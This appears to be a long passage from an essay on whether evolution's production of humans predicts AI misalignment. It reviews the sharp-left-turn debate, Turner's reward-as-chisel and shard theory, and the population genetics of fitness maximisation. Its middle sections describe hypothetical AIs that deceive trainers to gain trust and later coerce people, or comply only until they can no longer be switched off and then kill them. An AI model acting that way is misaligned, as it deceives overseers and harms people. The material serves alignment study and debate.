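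She would find much that she hadn't expected. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to suppress their hunger or prevent pregnancy. Some stay indoors and explore video games because of a drive that was supposed to make them explore their surroundings. Byrnes points out that many recent inventions, from ice cream to fentanyl, satisfy the old drives more directly than anything in the test environment did.

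The story avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs because Ev belongs in the designer's column of the table. She chose the learning algorithm and the rewards, each person learned from scratch within a lifetime, and the results still surprised her. The story also avoids the dispute between Cannell and his critics about whether humans are a success. Ev is fictional, so readers can decide for themselves whether she would be pleased that people replaced their DNA with something better, and Byrnes's argument only requires that she be surprised.

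Byrnes also thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Besides passing ideas on, people have to judge which ones make sense and then build on those. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating new options for itself, so its goals would have to keep working as intended in new situations. Pope had suggested that AIs will find it hard to become competent in a new field without gathering new data from it, which would make their progress easier to follow. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn vastly more from each measurement than others do, so you couldn't judge an AI's progress by counting its experiments.

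Byrnes considers the objection that Ev could have predicted many of her surprises. He hopes that AI programmers will do better, but he expects some of them to be careless, and he thinks her surprises look predictable partly because we already know what happened. The objection he takes most seriously is that developers have tools Ev didn't use. He doubts that testing a system before release can give them much confidence, because he has watched people all his life and is still very unsure what humanity will become. But he thinks supervising a system while it runs could make a big difference, because Ev was away for 100,000 years.

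So Byrnes and Pope agree on more than their titles suggest. One of Pope's three conditions for repeating evolution's failure was a learner that runs without supervision. Pope assumes no sensible developer would allow this, but Byrnes thinks developers may come close to it, because an AI that can run a company by itself is much more useful than one that must ask permission at every step.

### From pretraining to agents that keep notes

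Evolution as designer is the better comparison for the early stages of building a language model. Developers choose an architecture, and gradient descent then adjusts the parameters on a huge amount of text. Later, developers fine-tune the model with rewards for good answers. No stage corresponds to a genome building a new learner and then losing everything that learner learns. Pope thinks a model's values depend far more on its data than on its architecture, which is good news because developers choose the data.

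Reasoning models complicate this. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by rewarding good results. One commenter suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions, because the model does a lot of thinking between rewards. A reply pointed out two differences. Developers can reward or penalise the steps themselves, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps whatever it has already learned about human values each time it reasons, rather than starting from nothing. The replier expected the first difference to disappear, though, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem, and developers may let models reason in a form that people can't read.

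The comparison between evolution and AI training fits better after a model is released, at least if its parameters no longer change. The model must then rely on whatever goals it has in situations that its training didn't include.

The closest parallel to the human jump may come when such models can keep and share what they work out. Kulveit gave the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and finding that it had forgotten. Pope says a similar loss held other animals back, because what they learned in their short lives was lost when they died. A comment on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* imagines a company that trains an AI to think in a private internal code without letting its copies exchange notes, and then allows them to. Nobody has shown that the gain would be anything like the billionfold reserve in Pope's account of humans, and he doubts that AI development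 contains one. But the gain would come from the same mechanism he uses to explain the human jump.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes comparing training methods by their "slack", meaning how much a learner can develop before anything corrects it. A model that gets human feedback on every answer has little slack, while a system that rewrites its own learning process and picks its own data could have an immense amount. The essay suggests training two agents, one with frequent feedback and one with sparse, and measuring how well each one's alignment carries over to a new situation.

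If only the agent with sparse feedback went astray, that would support Pope's view that close supervision makes the difference, but also make Byrnes's worry about absent designers more pressing. If both went astray about equally, the differences between evolution and gradient descent would matter less than Pope thinks. A commenter doubted that measuring slack alone would end the dispute. The commenter expected people on Pope's side to concede if AI training had a lot of slack, but didn't expect people on Soares's side to concede if it had little, because they also doubt that humanity can or will use its control well.

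Pope proposes his own test. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, which make 88 pairs. Anyone can pick a pair at random, he writes, and check whether adding the advance makes the alignment technique work less well. He expects some interference, but none that is catastrophic or beyond what ordinary engineering can fix.

Neither experiment tests Gillen's claim that the outcome of a single run is unpredictable. To test it, developers would have to write down what they expect a model to prefer in unfamiliar situations, based only on its training data and rewards. They would then train the model once, without adjustments, and compare its preferences with their predictions.

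## The objection that no single objective is being aimed at

A mind can't miss a target that doesn't exist, and some critics think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails for this reason, regardless of how many children people have or how similar the learning algorithms are. They make three claims, often together: that evolution has no target, that an AI's reward is not a target either, and that people have no single goal that could match one. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued since 2007 that people have no single goal, and he thinks this supports the comparison.

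### Breeding moths for lightness

Sotala argues against an evolutionary target in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until soot blackened some of the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths then spread, and when the air got cleaner the light ones took over again. Selection favoured each colour in turn, and Sotala doubts that it was also favouring some further thing called fitness the whole time.

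He imagines breeding moths himself because he likes light ones. He starts with 100 moths, and a single gene controls their colour. There are 120 copies of the light variant and 80 of the dark one. He lets a moth breed if it looks light enough to him, which includes some moths that carry the dark variant, and each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies. The fitness of a variant is the number of copies in the next generation divided by the number in this one:

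light variant: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark variant: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

A breeder who favours light moths over dark ones is breeding for lightness, and it would be odd to say that he is breeding for fitness. The fitness values of the two variants measure how strongly he favours lightness. If he preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have the higher value, because whichever variant a breeder selects has the higher fitness by definition. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also acts on particular traits.

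The traits that selection favors can reverse even when the physical environment stays the same. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote to it, which takes energy but kills their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither do better. Once hardly any bacteria are protected, those that make both have the advantage again.

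On this view, we could reasonably expect selection to produce people who look after their children and are sometimes jealous of their partners, as it has, but not people who pursue fitness. Sotala adds that someone who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion fixed, so the AI should be more likely than an animal to do what its training selected for.

### Long fur in the cold

The arithmetic of selection is the same for Sotala's breeder and his birds, but one commenter on the post argued that the causal order is reversed. The breeder picks a colour, perhaps at random, and then makes sure that moths of that colour reproduce. In nature the surroundings come first, and a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce there. Even when the favoured colour changes, it is favoured for the same reason, so the commenter thought that survival and reproduction were closer to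 what selection optimises than any list of colours.

Another reply was that selecting for fitness and selecting for the traits that currently increase it are the same selection under two descriptions. If a species moves from a cold place to a warm one, you can say that selection favoured long fur and later short fur, or that it always favoured "long fur if it's cold, otherwise short fur". Some animals do grow their coats this way. If you kept adding conditions until the rule covered every situation, it would be enormous and would amount to maximising fitness. Selection would favour that rule everywhere, but no animal could carry it, because genes and brains have limited room and species lose adaptations they no longer use.

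So evolution could never select for fitness *instead of* various useful traits. Complexity limited what it produced, and the replier expects the same of AI. If developers reward an AI for acting on human values, they will get an AI that matches those values on the training data in the simplest way.

A third person asked why fitness should count as less real than the objective in machine learning. At each step, gradient descent only follows the direction that improves the score on the current batch of data, much as natural selection favours whichever traits are spreading at the moment.

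Much of this disagreement was about the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. The commenter who defended the comparison granted that fitness is less stable than the objective in ordinary image classification, but thought it was quite similar to the objective in reinforcement learning with several agents. Early in training, AlphaGo might be rewarded for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but not once its opponents have learned to defend against it.

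Sotala replied that AlphaGo is still always rewarded for winning. To resemble the bacteria, it would have to be rewarded for winning until it won consistently, then for losing until it lost consistently, and so on. The bacteria seem a poor match for this, because making the toxin is a tactic and the bacteria that spread are always the ones that leave more copies. Sotala partly anticipates this answer and says the real difference is in the learner. AlphaGo's rewards consistently push it towards one end, a winning board, which it can work towards directly. Humans got a mixture of motives, some closely connected to reproduction and others, like wanting to make great art, only loosely.

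That is a better argument, but it shifts the question from whether the criterion changed to what the learner was able to pursue. It also assumes that AlphaGo aims to win. The commenter suspected that AlphaGo was mostly a collection of drives for different board situations, and said this would be hard to settle without better tools for looking inside the program.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner developed a parallel argument about AI training around 2022, when he was a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and Turner thinks this has led people to expect that the trained system will want reward. He calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

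In Turner's example, you go out for pizza with friends after work. The taste sets off a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". You become more likely to think and act this way again. But few of those thoughts were about reward, so strengthening them needn't make you want reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the learner but needn't resemble what it carves.

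A commenter on Sotala's post used the equation for REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, to make the same point. In simplified form, when a system takes an action a in a situation s, the algorithm changes its parameters θ like this:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. G, the reward that followed, only multiplies the size of the step, so doubling the reward doubles the change. Reward measures how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action, just as fitness in the moth example measured how strongly the breeder favoured a colour. The equation doesn't require the system to have any concept of G.

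Turner also rejects the inference that selecting agents for high reward will produce agents that pursue reward. As with the red doors, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. He offers evolution as a counterexample to the general inference, since it selected for fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. Turner thinks people draw overly strong conclusions from evolution, but he uses the human case himself, only for the modest claim that agents need not pursue what they were selected for.

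The scope of Turner's claim is disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the blogger Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument was about algorithms like REINFORCE, which don't plan ahead using a model of the world, and he accepts that at least one theoretical agent would maximise its reward. He also thinks many people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same.

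Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that a system would acquire other values before it could think about reward. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before they receive any, so later training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimiser.

Some of the disagreement may come from using "goal" to mean two things. *Two notions of a goal* separates a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which its learning improves. After training ends, an AI can keep acting towards its target states even though the metric no longer has any effect. People never stop learning, so the two are harder to tell apart in us. According to the essay, evolution isn't helpful for explaining this distinction, because babies start with very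 few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

### The pull-request farm

If a reward is only a tool for shaping a system, it may make little sense to ask whether the system has adopted it as a goal. Turner draws this conclusion in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which argues against a plan for building safe AI in which developers first write down an objective that captures what they want, and then get the AI to care only about that objective.

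Suppose developers want diamonds and reward an AI according to how many diamonds a smart person expects from each of its plans. An AI that adopted this objective would care about the person's estimates, so it would prefer a plan that fooled the person to one that made diamonds. Turner would rather use rewards to build an AI that cares about diamonds, whether or not the rewards themselves express that goal. Similarly, people training a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't what they ultimately want it to do.

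Turner claims that human values also came about without this kind of alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to set off his brain's reward system. Past rewards shaped his loyalty, and he now acts out of that loyalty. Turner calls such values "inner alignment failures on the reward circuitry in the human brain", and argues that trying to eliminate inner alignment failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

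There is some tension here, since a learner can't fail to adopt reward as its target if reward was never a target. Turner can avoid this by saying only that people come to value things other than reward. His conclusion is also less comforting than it sounds, because the process that produced the soldier's loyalty worked on human brains and has also produced plenty of cruelty.

Rohin Shah, who led the research on goal misgeneralisation, has a more practical complaint about the terms "inner" and "outer". He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz about an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In training, the AI gets a reward each time programmers accept a pull request, and they never misjudge whether one is useful. After its release, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers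 called this outer misalignment.

Shah then added that the AI had noticed it was in training, and that it wrote useful code only to gain people's trust while it planned the farms. Nearly everyone called this inner misalignment. But the new story only adds information to the old one, so the old one can't have been a clear case of outer misalignment. The researchers changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed it.

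Useful code and a programmer's acceptance always went together in training, so it is unclear which one was the objective. If it was useful code, the AI failed to adopt it, but if it was acceptance, the AI adopted it perfectly and the developers chose badly. To decide, you would have to know what reward the AI *would have* received on the farm, a situation that never came up. One commenter added that this imaginary reward had no effect on the AI, so classifying the failure by it makes little sense.

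Someone else proposed sorting failures by whether the AI was ever rewarded in training for doing something its programmers didn't want. In both stories it wasn't, so both would be inner misalignment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests going by the main cause, which could be wrong rewards or the learner's inductive biases (its tendency to pick up some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well). Shah considers this an improvement but says there is often no single main cause. He accepts that some simple cases are clear and finds the distinction more useful for planning how to build an AI than for labelling what went wrong.

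The human case has a similar problem. Contraception looks like an inner failure if evolution is the trainer, and more like an outer failure if evolution is the designer. But the problem doesn't affect every claim about humans. Selection is acting now on people who use contraception, and those who have fewer children as a result usually pass on fewer copies of their genes.

### Friends, fruit and spiders

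The claim that people have no single goal is the least controversial of the three. Yudkowsky already held this view in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he points out that we can enjoy sex whether or not it could lead to a baby.

Pope and Turner's *shard theory* describes how experience could produce many separate values within one lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. This activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on the person's decisions that is active only in some contexts. Turner thinks of values in general this way, so that someone who values doing well at school has an influence within them that, in a range of situations, pushes them towards plans that lead to learning, good grades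 and the respect of their classmates.

Shard theory is still imprecise. One reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons ever move between shards. The reply was that answering this would probably require a mathematical description of shards. Another reader objected that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases, which a theory based on experience has to allow for.

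Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI will probably end up with its own jumble of drives, and that developers shouldn't expect to give it exactly the right goal. Soares adds that human values are much more complicated than genetic fitness and so should be harder to instill in an AI.

Turner infers nearly the opposite. He also expects AIs to learn many values, but he thinks this means developers don't have to get all of them right. If an AI cares strongly about both people and paperclips, he expects it to protect people as well as make paperclips. The same resources can often serve several values, as when someone who likes apples and bananas buys both on one trip to the shop. He concludes that many values make total failure easier to prevent but total success harder to achieve.

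He concedes that an AI could remove a weak concern for humans, just as a person with a mild aversion to spiders may decide that the aversion is silly and get rid of it through therapy. He also admits that he hasn't worked out how the different values would reach a compromise. Human behavior fits the idea of a compromise fairly well, since most people still have some children along with everything else they want. But we can't infer from this whether humanity could live with a comparable share of an AI's attention.

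Sotala argues that people were selected to want many things, so it isn't a failure of alignment when they sometimes put other things ahead of children. He thinks an AI trained to care only about human wellbeing might stay on course better than we have, because no other aim would compete with that one. But Turner thinks a mind with a single goal goes against the way values normally form. If Turner is right, Sotala can't count on getting the single-goal AI he is hopeful about.

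### Nobody to disappoint

Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it would have preferred us to have many descendants or many copies of our DNA. He says this is "not exactly making the situation any better". Even if evolution could shout that it had really wanted us to stick to our genes, we wouldn't much care. He thinks an AI could see us the same way. It might recognise that, on some interpretations, humans would dislike what it was doing, but carry on because it had decided we were too incoherent to have clear goals.

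This is a good answer to anyone who is reassured by evolution's lack of a target. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that AIs will develop unintended goals, because it describes how a mind might treat its makers once it has such goals.

### The weak argument and the strong one

Sotala accepts the weak argument from evolution, that a behaviour can outlast its usefulness, but not the strong one, which predicts that an AI's behaviour will become almost unrecognisable. He points out that most people still want children, and objects that the strong argument requires evolution to have consistently selected for one thing. If it didn't, a simpler explanation of modern behaviour is that we were never selected for anything so specific.

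He also suspects that the strong argument is a bait-and-switch. It starts from the fact that our ancestors weren't intelligent enough to have fitness as their only goal, and concludes that AIs will probably be misaligned too. But developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the beginning.

The commenter who brought up AlphaGo replied that the argument for a sharp left turn doesn't depend on a single target. It needs only some drives that are abstract enough to lead to very different actions when the world changes. Human drives range from blinking, where the drive and the behaviour are practically the same thing, to curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which leave people to work out what to do. For nearly all of history, nobody could have eradicated a disease. Then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people set up international organisations, manufactured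 vaccines and got rid of smallpox. They had no new drive to eradicate diseases, but new knowledge led them to act differently on their old drives.

An AI could change its behaviour just as suddenly without any change in what it wants. Suppose it has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles, and pleases people only because they can switch it off. Once they no longer can, it kills them and makes squiggles.

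Sotala doesn't think the eradication of smallpox was an example of a sharp left turn. If you told people in the distant past about a group who found magic that could destroy a disease forever, they might wonder why the group bothered to help other tribes, but they would understand the motive. A warrior from a tribe that admired killing might find our society disgusting, but Sotala thinks the warrior could come to like it if he saw that there were other ways to earn love, respect and power. If an AI carried its drives into new situations in the same way, Sotala expects we would generally be happy with the result.

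That would be true if the AI had good drives to begin with. But the AI that wants squiggles is also completely faithful to its original drive, which is what makes it dangerous. The stability that Sotala finds in humans is therefore reassuring only if developers can tell which drive they have instilled. But the two AIs would behave alike for as long as people could switch them off.

### The human case without an objective

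We can describe what happened to humans without the word "objective". For a very long time, genes spread if they gave people drives that led them to survive and have descendants in the environment of the time. People still have those drives, but their environment has changed, and many now have far fewer descendants than they could. Most people who understand this don't try to change what they want.

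This version doesn't include the claims that evolution was aiming at anything or that people have one goal, and Sotala could accept nearly all of it. It still supports a slightly reworded form of the original argument's most modest conclusion, that a process can favour a drive because of the drive's effects without producing a mind that wants those effects.

The objection does more to weaken the claim that AIs will go astray by default. If humans had a single target and missed it completely, we might learn something from the size of the miss about how far AIs are likely to stray. Without a target, we can't measure such a distance, and a forecaster has to say which drives a particular kind of training will favour and what those drives will lead to in new surroundings. The forecast of catastrophe always needed separate arguments, which this objection doesn't affect.

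The objections also apply much less to AI developers than to evolution. In one experiment mentioned by the commenter with the REINFORCE equation, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The commenter points out that this was very consistent with everything it had done in training, so someone who looked at its past actions could have predicted it. But the researchers wanted the mouse to find the cheese. Evolution had no intentions for us, but developers can say in advance what they want from an AI and check whether they got it.

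## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Biologists themselves disagree about whether natural selection maximises anything. Behavioural ecologists routinely assume that it leads organisms to act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and some of their textbooks start from this assumption. Most population geneticists, who study mathematically how gene variants become more or less common, doubt that anyone can justify it. The philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that go by the same name:

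| What has high fitness | Where evolution settles | Which way evolution moves |
|---|---|---|
| The population on average | A population is stable only when its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection raises the average |
| Each organism | A population is stable only when every organism has the best form or behaviour open to it | Selection moves the population towards that state |

A population might keep improving without reaching a maximum, so a claim about the direction of change can be true when the matching claim about where the population settles is false. Similarly, each organism may be doing the best it can, given what the others do, even though average fitness is not at its maximum and all of them would have more offspring if they all did something else.

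### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses it as the starting point for a defence of the idea that adaptations have a purpose. In slightly simplified notation:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is anything we can measure in each individual, such as its height. The bar means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in average z from parents to offspring. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with a high z tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. In the last term, Δz is the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's z, and E is an average over all parents.

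The first term therefore measures selection, and the second measures any consistent difference between parents and their offspring. The equation follows from the definitions by algebra, so it holds for every population, including one heading for extinction.

Sotala's moth breeder provides a small example. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, 60% of the gene copies for colour are the light variant at the start, and the breeder's preferences give the three kinds of moth different chances of breeding:

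| Light copies | Share of moths | Chance of breeding | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.36 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The average chance of breeding is 0.8, and dividing each moth's chance by 0.8 gives its relative fitness. Let z be the fraction of a moth's two colour genes that are light, so z is 1, 0.5 or 0. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages:

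cov(w, z) = (0.36 × 1.25 × 1) + (0.48 × 0.9375 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.6) = 0.075

The second term of the Price equation is zero because a moth with one copy of the light variant passes it to half of its offspring on average. The variant's share therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.675.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Forty years before Price, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had asked what selection does to fitness itself. His answer, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, looks like this for a species with separate generations:

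Δ_NS W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

W̄ is the population's average fitness, which for the moths is their average chance of breeding. Δ_NS W̄ is the part of the change in W̄ that Fisher attributed to natural selection. The additive genetic variance, σ²_A, measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of the separate effects of their genes. To find it for a single gene, you plot individuals' fitness against the number of copies they carry, draw the straight line that fits best, and average the squared difference between each individual's value on the line and W̄.

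Each light copy adds 0.25 to a moth's chance of breeding, so the line fits perfectly:

σ²_A = 0.36 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.48 × (0.75 − 0.8)² + 0.16 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.03

predicted rise = 0.03 / 0.8 = 0.0375

We can check this directly. The average chance of breeding is 0.5 plus half the light variant's share, so when the share reaches 0.675, the average has risen by 0.0375, from 0.8 to 0.8375.

A variance can't be negative, so the change that Fisher attributed to selection can't be negative either. He compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, and many readers took it as proof that populations keep getting fitter. According to one of the textbooks that Sotala quotes, the theorem implies that average fitness would rise by a few per cent per generation if nothing else changed, but changing environments and harmful mutations continually cancel these gains.

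Suppose the breeder changes his mind after one generation and reverses the chances, so that moths with two light copies breed half the time and moths with none always breed. The light variant's share is still 0.675, but the average chance of breeding is now only 0.6625. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, uses a rule from basic calculus to show how Fisher's theorem deals with cases like this:

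ΔW̄ = b · Δp + p′ · Δb

In this equation, p lists how common each gene variant is, b lists the variants' average effects on fitness, and the prime marks the next generation. The lists also include a constant for the fitness that doesn't depend on these variants. The first term is the change in fitness due to changes in how common the variants are, with their effects held fixed. The second is the change due to changes in those effects. For the moths, the first term is +0.0375 and the second is −0.175, so average fitness falls by 0.1375.

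Fisher's theorem concerns only the first term. For decades most readers thought it concerned the total, and they rejected it when models showed that average fitness can fall. Price corrected the misreading in 1972, but his correction didn't become widely known until 1989. Plutynski (2005), in *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, is among those who now accept that the theorem is true if its terms are used strictly as Fisher defined them. But because the theorem covers only the first term, it doesn't establish that average fitness rises, let alone that it reaches a maximum.

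### A gene that spreads and harms everyone

A change of mind by the breeder comes from outside the population, but a spreading gene can also change what fitness its carriers and everyone else have. In a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre described a gene that helps its carriers slightly while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. To put numbers on it, suppose that carriers have 10% more offspring than non-carriers and pass the gene to all of them. If the gene's share of the population is p, everyone's reproduction falls by 30% times p:

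fitness of carriers = 1.1 × (1 − 0.3p)

fitness of non-carriers = 1 − 0.3p

average fitness = (1 + 0.1p) × (1 − 0.3p)

Carriers are 10% fitter than non-carriers, however common the gene is. If 1% of the population has it at first, a majority does after 49 generations and more than 99% do after 97. Average fitness falls as the gene spreads, from 1 when nobody has it to 0.77 when everyone does. If a population with a fitness of 1 exactly replaces itself, one in which everyone has the gene shrinks by 23% per generation. TekhneMakre also described the opposite gene, which slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone, and selection eliminates it.

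Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the population has the gene, the part of the change in average fitness that Fisher attributed to selection is about +0.0020, because carriers do better than non-carriers and the gene is spreading. The other part is about −0.0075, because the gene's spread lowers everyone's fitness. Average fitness therefore falls by about 0.0055 in that generation.

Sotala describes a similar textbook case in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken and die, which leaves more water and nutrients for the new trees. A trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, but growing one is worth it while most neighbours are short. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and produce much less fruit than the bushes did.

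Sotala's toxin-making bacteria replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so they never settle, even into a bad state. The winner at each stage is fitter than its rivals, but after a full round the bacteria are back where they started.

### Whether the rest of the change counts as selection

In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the Oxford biologist Grafen (2018) argues that Fisher was right to attribute only the first term to selection. He supports this partly with a calculation for one gene, where individuals with two, one or no copies of a variant have fitnesses of 1.2, 1 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. If they mate at random, average fitness rises by about 0.007 in the next generation, but if they fertilise themselves, it rises by 0.022. The parents have the same numbers of offspring in both cases, so selection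 is equally strong, and Fisher's term is 0.011 both times. The differences come from how mating combines genes in the offspring, which can change the average value of a trait even when everyone is equally fit.

Grafen also excludes any later change in what a gene does for its carriers. Natural selection works without foresight, so Grafen thinks we should measure it by the conditions in which it acts, not by what happens afterwards. He adds that average fitness is a poor measure of adaptation. If limited food or space keeps a population at a constant size, each individual replaces itself on average in every generation, so average fitness stays at 1 however much better the organisms become at finding food.

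Birch objects that selection often causes the later changes too, because it makes some genes more common, which alters what other copies of those genes do for their carriers. Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, had suggested that Fisher's term might be the effect of selection in a constant environment, counting an organism's other genes as part of the environment. Birch replies that selection in a constant environment is impossible in these cases, because selection changes the environment whenever it acts.

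The +0.0020 and the −0.0075 both result from the same increase in the harmful gene. Grafen's way of counting helps explain why the gene spreads, but it would be misleading to say that selection is making the shrinking population fitter. Frank points out that the mathematics can't settle the matter, since the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when they ask what selection causes. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, a later paper by Grafen, presents the theorem mainly as a proposal for two definitions, one of fitness and one of "due to natural selection". It also accepts that Fisher's way of measuring selection's effect is "not quite right".

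Gardner draws a different lesson from such cases. In his example, selfishness spreads because selfish individuals do better than their peers, although everyone ends up worse off. Someone who assumed that individuals maximise their own fitness would have predicted this correctly. In his view, population geneticists who showed that average fitness can fall had refuted the idea that adaptations exist for the good of the species, but not the idea that individuals maximise their own fitness.

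### Hamilton's rule

Gardner's defence needs an amendment when relatives affect one another, because a gene can then spread even if it lowers the fitness of the individual who acts on it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative:

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. If a woman has one child fewer because she helps her sister raise three more, then r is one-half, rB is 1.5 and C is 1, so selection favours a gene for helping. If she does the same for a first cousin, r is one-eighth and rB is 0.375, so selection works against the gene.

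An individual's fitness can be counted in two ways. The first counts all of her own offspring, including those who exist only because relatives helped. The second leaves out the offspring she owes to others' help and adds the extra offspring that others have because of her help, multiplied by her relatedness to those she helped. This second total is her inclusive fitness in the strict sense. It excludes nieces who would have existed without her, so it is different from a count of her relatives.

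Both accounts predict the same change in the gene pool. But a woman's inclusive fitness depends only on what she does, while the number of children she has also depends on how much her relatives help her. Gardner therefore argues that organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness. He also restates Fisher's theorem in terms of inclusive fitness, and this version too covers only the part of the change that he attributes to selection.

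The second account works only if we can say how many offspring each act of help produced. Suppose a bird's two helpers would save one chick each if they worked alone, but together they save four. Two of those chicks depend on both helpers, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Hamilton's rule can still predict whether helping spreads if B and C are averages for the current population. But B, the average benefit of helping, then depends on how many others help, so it changes as the gene for helping spreads, and the best behaviour can change too.

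This is why biologists who use inclusive fitness often assume *additive effects*, where the effects of separate acts simply add up. *Weak selection* can make this assumption nearly true. If a gene variant changes each helper's contribution by only 1%, the extra effect of two helpers having it is typically around 1% of 1%, which is small enough to ignore. So the case for inclusive fitness is strongest when evolution happens through many small changes.

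But the claim about average fitness fails even when selection is weak. If the harmful gene gave its carriers a 0.1% advantage and cut everyone's reproduction by 0.3% times its frequency, it would still spread to everyone, and average fitness would fall from 1 to about 0.998.

### Grafen's links and their critics

Gardner says only that organisms *appear designed* to maximise inclusive fitness. They can appear so without succeeding, just as a broken watch's parts still show what it was for. Biologists can assume that an animal behaves optimally, work out what it should do, and look for something they have missed if it does something else. Gardner calls this a research method rather than a hypothesis, and thinks it has been very successful. Its success doesn't show that organisms have reached maximum fitness, and Gardner agrees that they often haven't.

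Grafen tried to prove something stronger in a project called Formal Darwinism, which connects the Price equation to the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. Birch summarises the result as four links:

- If every organism does the best it can, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is nothing for selection to act on yet, but a better alternative would spread.
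- If some organisms do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with how well they do.
- If there is nothing for selection to act on and no alternative would spread, every organism is doing the best it can.

In 2014 Grafen took the links to support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

The proof assumes that there is no mutation, that every gene gets a fair chance of reaching the offspring, and that all organisms face the same problems. It also assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do or on how common its behaviour is. Grafen later extended the links to social behaviour by replacing personal fitness with inclusive fitness, but he still assumed that fitness doesn't depend on how common a behaviour is, which is false for both the trees and the bacteria.

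Birch's main objection is that Grafen's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be stable. Suppose that individuals with one copy each of variants A and B are the fittest, and that everyone has this combination. All of them are optimal, so the links imply that there is nothing for selection to change. But if they mate at random, a quarter of the next generation will have two copies of A and another quarter two copies of B, so half the population will no longer be optimal.

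Sickle-cell anaemia shows the reverse. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both variants in the population in a stable balance, even though some people in every generation have the disease and others have no protection. Grafen has discussed such cases and conceded that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

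The biologist Peter Hammerstein has suggested that evolution behaves like a streetcar, which makes several temporary stops before the last one. For example, a mutation might one day protect people from malaria without causing anaemia, and the population would then move on from its present balance. This view gives more support to the idea that organisms end up with the best options available, but only if suitable mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough. It does not support Grafen's proof, which excludes mutation.

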